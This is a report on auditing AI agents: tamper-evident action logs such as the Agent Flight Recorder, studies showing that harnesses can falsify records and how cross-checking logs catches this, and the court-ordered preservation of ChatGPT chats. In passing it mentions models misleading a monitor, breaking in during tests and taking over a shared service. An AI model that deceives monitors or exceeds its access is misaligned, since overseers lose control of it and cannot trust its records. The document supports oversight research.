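*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) specifies the record in more detail, with eight fields for each action. The fields for the agent that deleted the accounts department's folder while tidying a shared drive might read as follows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes to delete the folder "Accounts" |
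| Policy evaluation | Version 7 of the deletion rule requires a person's approval |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and the exact question on the screen |
| Execution | The command that the software actually ran |
| Effects | 412 files deleted, no errors |
| Context provenance | The hash of the outdated list of unused folders, and whether this was the live drive or a test copy |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
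| Delegation provenance | Who asked for the clean-up, and what they allowed the agent to do |

Because intent and execution are separate fields, an investigator could tell whether the model chose the wrong folder or the software garbled a correct instruction.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning text because it varies between models and may contain private information, and because some providers may forbid customers to log it. An international group of AI safety experts, who met in Singapore in May 2026, instead asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, along with inputs, tool calls and results. Auditability is one of the group's ten principles for managing AI agents, and it requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The group also asks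 developers to let users inspect what an agent did for them, and asks the organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs against tampering. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

The incidents at Anthropic support keeping the model's reasoning, which misled a monitor in one case but in another was the only thing that would have triggered an alarm. The Flight Recorder's design can solve the privacy problem by encrypting sensitive content, storing it separately and putting only its hash in the chain. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Reasoning text could go into the same encrypted store if the model's provider permits it.

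### Tests and costs of the Flight Recorder

The Flight Recorder links its records in a chain and builds a tree from each batch of 100. It combines the tree's root with the hash from the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single company can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and tested which layers of protection revealed the change.

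| Type of tampering | Plain log | Chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second, consistent version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain caught 90% of changes because one of the ten positions tested was the last record, which has no later record to check it against. It missed only changes to that record. The bottom row matters most in a dispute with the operator. It covers the bank manager who recalculates everything after his edit, a forgery that only the published hash exposed.

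Recording each action took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. The time for Aegis is far longer because it includes checking the rules and a trip to a server. At 48 microseconds per record, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 records would take a forger about five seconds.

At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or about $2.30 on a cheaper network connected to it. If the agent takes one action a second, a forger has up to 100 seconds to change a record before its hash is published. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. Most of the tests used simulated activity, but Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured the delay on five real runs of a coding agent,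 with 38 actions in total.

They compare blockchains with cheaper ways to give outsiders a hash, such as a timestamping service, but do not test the alternatives. They accept that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the two sides have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. Two companies whose agents are dealing with each other for the first time might need one, but a bank and its regulator hardly do.

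### A valid chain of false records

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with Aider, a program that runs coding agents, by adding a hash chain to its log and then making it write false records. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because Aider calculated the hashes after falsifying the contents.

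Logs can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nothing in those records suggested a gap. They also reviewed 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program itself.

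Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies.

Dai and colleagues detected tampering by keeping their own log outside the agent program, at the points where it contacted the model and where it acted on the computer. Comparing the two logs revealed events that were missing from the program's record or invented in it. In the final test, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate on similar records is probably below 4%. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before those runs, so they could not have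 adjusted the rules to fit the results.

### Separate logs for the same action

An operator can run a similar check by comparing logs from systems it already has. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent, the server that grants permissions and the gateway that handles all external mail each keep a log. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway's log lists four.

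The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could provide such a record in future by noting which program submitted each message. For a different email, the agent's log has an entry for a user clicking "confirm" in the chat window, but the permission server's log has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim is much harder, because the firm has to match every outgoing email with an approval.

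Zhao recommends that every operator name a second system to record each type of important action, and routinely compare its log with the agent's. The second system must be outside the agent's control, unlike the shared service that OpenAI's agents took over. The agent must also be unable to bypass it. A mail gateway, for example, cannot log a message that an agent posts on a public website.

Bindschaedler and colleagues face the same limit, since their recorder misses any action that bypasses it. They suggest running the checkpoint on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to secretly switch off recording, but they have not built it yet.

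### Recording actions or blocking them

Nian and colleagues discuss the objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than recording them. The objection is serious, because even a perfect record of how an agent deleted a database does not bring the data back. They reply that someone may still have to explain why the system stopped an action, trace what happened after it allowed one, or find out who overrode it, all of which require a record. They add that the same checkpoint can block and record, as Aegis does within its 8.3 milliseconds.

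The tests of Aegis support their reply. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it could still miss up to about 6% of similar attacks. To find the ones it missed, the company would need a record of the calls it allowed. Aegis also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would be interrupted about 12 times, and the staff would need the records to work out which rule was causing the interruptions.

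If a company can implement only blocking or recording, blocking should come first for actions it cannot undo. With a shared checkpoint it rarely has to choose, but it must decide what happens when recording fails. The Flight Recorder lets an agent continue when the blockchain is unavailable, so records without outside protection accumulate. That is acceptable while the agent is only reading files. The checkpoint could make the agent wait until an outside party has received the hash before it makes a large payment or deletes a database.

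## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

A hash chain can reveal that someone has altered a record, but it cannot restore one that the operator has deleted. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, even those that users had asked it to delete, to preserve evidence for a copyright case. A company that stores chats to investigate safety failures faces the same conflict between keeping evidence and protecting its users' privacy.

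### Why the deleted chats mattered

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other news publishers filed similar suits. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for people who have not paid to read them. Users' chats would be the most direct evidence of that.

OpenAI normally keeps a chat until the user deletes it, and then erases it within 30 days. It also erases "temporary" chats within 30 days and API logs after 30 days. In January 2024 the Times reminded OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI replied in February that it could not feasibly keep everything indefinitely, and says the newspaper did not object for ten months. Each side therefore blames the other for the chats deleted in 2024.

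In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she had no clear answer, and the plaintiffs had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

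The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a "zero data retention" contract were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers.

Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, illustrates her concern with the example of a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If many users did this, a sample of the remaining chats would understate how often ChatGPT copies articles. Suppose users delete 10% of all chats, and ChatGPT copies an article in 1 in 1,000 of the chats they keep but in 20 in 1,000 of those they delete. The true rate is 2.9 in 1,000, but even a large sample of the surviving chats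 would put it at about 1 in 1,000.

In June, OpenAI (2025) objected to the order before the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that the plaintiffs had no evidence that users delete chats to hide their activity, and that it already had tens of billions of chats to sample. People had confided in ChatGPT about illnesses, relationships and business secrets, trusting OpenAI's promise to delete chats on request. Members of the public also protested, and one accused the publishers of "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties" in a motion to join the case. Wang rejected that motion on procedural grounds.

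API customers could not choose individual logs to delete, so Wang's hypothetical did not apply to them. This was OpenAI's best argument, but Wang kept the API under the order.

Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That inference may justify saving evidence temporarily, but it doesn't establish that deleted chats differ from the rest. Wang had already told the two sides to test this by comparing samples of deleted chats with samples of the others. The plaintiffs later described the test in a court filing, but the results are blacked out in the public version.

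Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had said in May that the order was "not forever". OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the plaintiffs had named, most of them news sites.

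### Twenty million chats

The plaintiffs also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million, but then declined to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and hand over only those. News Plaintiffs (2025), a letter from the publishers to Wang, calls OpenAI's privacy objection "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

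On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with the users' identities removed. OpenAI appealed. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the plaintiffs had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 chats, might support their claim that ChatGPT recites their articles.

Wang thought the other chats might also be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. She thought the smaller sample, the removal of identities and a court order limiting how the lawyers could use the chats protected users' privacy sufficiently, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but he found that ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words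 to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per chat. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles and books.

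### The dispute in late 2026

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order of May 2025, including more than a million that belonged in the sample, and replaced those with other chats. The publishers say that 10% of the sample was replaced, although their own counts come to about 9%. They also say that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it already had tools to do so and had removed personal details from 78 million chats by June 2023. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown widespread copying.

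These are one side's allegations, but Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, lists no ruling, though OpenAI chooses what to list there. The court had also not yet decided whether to settle the fair use question without a trial when Rijo (2026) reported on the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

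### Private facts in safety records

A man might tell a chatbot that he has taken warfarin, a blood thinner, since a stroke he is hiding from his employer, and ask whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot might say yes, even though taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. If he ends up in hospital, the chat may be the only evidence of what the chatbot told him. An investigator would need his medical details to judge the answer, because the same answer would be harmless for many other people.

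Wang's concern about deleted chats also applies to measuring how often a chatbot fails. People may be especially likely to delete chats about illness, crime or self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage. A company that checks only the chats users keep could therefore underestimate its chatbot's failure rate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies can keep personal data, including such a chat. It sets no fixed period, so a company has to justify its own by a stated purpose, and a possible future need is a weak justification. This gives a chatbot's operator a legal reason to delete chats. The operator often has no legal duty to keep them, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not normally apply to an ordinary chatbot.

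Keeping less data also protects users from later court orders. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that OpenAI would not collect so much data if it really cared about privacy.

A hospital may want a zero data retention contract because patients' details then never enter OpenAI's logs. But if the hospital's assistant gives dangerous advice, OpenAI has no record of it, so the hospital needs to keep its own logs for investigators to rely on.

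### Keeping less, and what an investigator loses

A company can keep a random sample of chats and delete the rest. If OpenAI had 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million would be one in 1,000. A failure that occurs in one chat in 100,000 would appear about 200 times in the sample, enough for a fair estimate of its frequency. But the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including any particular chat, such as the warfarin one, so it would rarely help investigate a particular accident.

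**Removing identities.** Software that deletes names, addresses and passwords from a chat may also delete the word "warfarin" as a medical detail, which makes the dangerous answer look like ordinary advice. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions caused a similar problem, and the publishers complain that even the later version hid some of their names and web addresses. Removing too little is also risky. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that people can often trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. A man who describes his stroke, his job and his town may be recognisable without his name. If the company removes identities completely, however, it can't warn people who received a dangerous answer.

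A company could delete the warfarin chat after 30 days and keep only its hash. Suppose an outside body received the hash, shortened here to 8d3f, on the day of the chat.

| What happens six months later | What the hash can show |
|---|---|
| The man produces an exact copy of the chat | The copy also gives 8d3f, so it is genuine |
| He produces a copy in which he has changed one word | The copy gives b60a, so it is not the original text |
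| He has deleted his copy too | Nothing about the advice, because nobody can turn 8d3f back into text |

The hash therefore helps only if somebody else has kept the chat. That copy must be exact down to the last space, so the company would need to let users download chats in a fixed format. A short message can also be guessed from its hash, because someone who suspects that it says "I had a stroke" can hash those words and see whether the codes match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each chat before hashing it and giving that number only to the user.

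A company can keep the full text of chats but encrypt it and let only a few people read it. OpenAI says it stores the chats it saved under the preservation order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can open. This approach preserves the most evidence, but users have to trust the team, and a court can still order the company to open the system. Restricted access may also make investigators' work harder. The publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room in San Francisco, and they complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week.

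In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it was developing client-side encryption, which would make messages unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a human reviewer. Once chats were encrypted this way, an investigator could read the warfarin chat only with the man's help, and if he died his family might not have the key. The company would also be unable to search old chats for a failure that its automated systems had missed.

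**Longer retention for flagged chats.** OpenAI's agreement to keep preserving chats from about 90 websites' accounts is a form of targeted retention. A safety team could similarly delete most chats after 30 days but keep suspected failures for two years. Suppose a service handles 10 million chats a day, of which 1,000 contain a dangerous answer. If a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the company would keep about 10,800 of each day's chats for two years instead of all 10 million. It would still delete the 200 dangerous answers a day that the detector missed, and it would keep about 10,000 harmless chats from each day, many of them probably on sensitive subjects because the detector looks for those.

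A 30-day limit on unflagged records would also have destroyed some of the transcripts in which Anthropic later found its models' break-ins. But those transcripts came from tests, and keeping all test records poses much less risk to the public's privacy than keeping all customers' chats.

For customers' chats, the company could let users flag a conversation to preserve it. The man with the warfarin prescription could then save his chat from the hospital, as long as he did so before the 30 days ran out. Internal bleeding might well appear in that time, but someone who gets wrong information about a legal deadline from a chatbot may not find out for a year.
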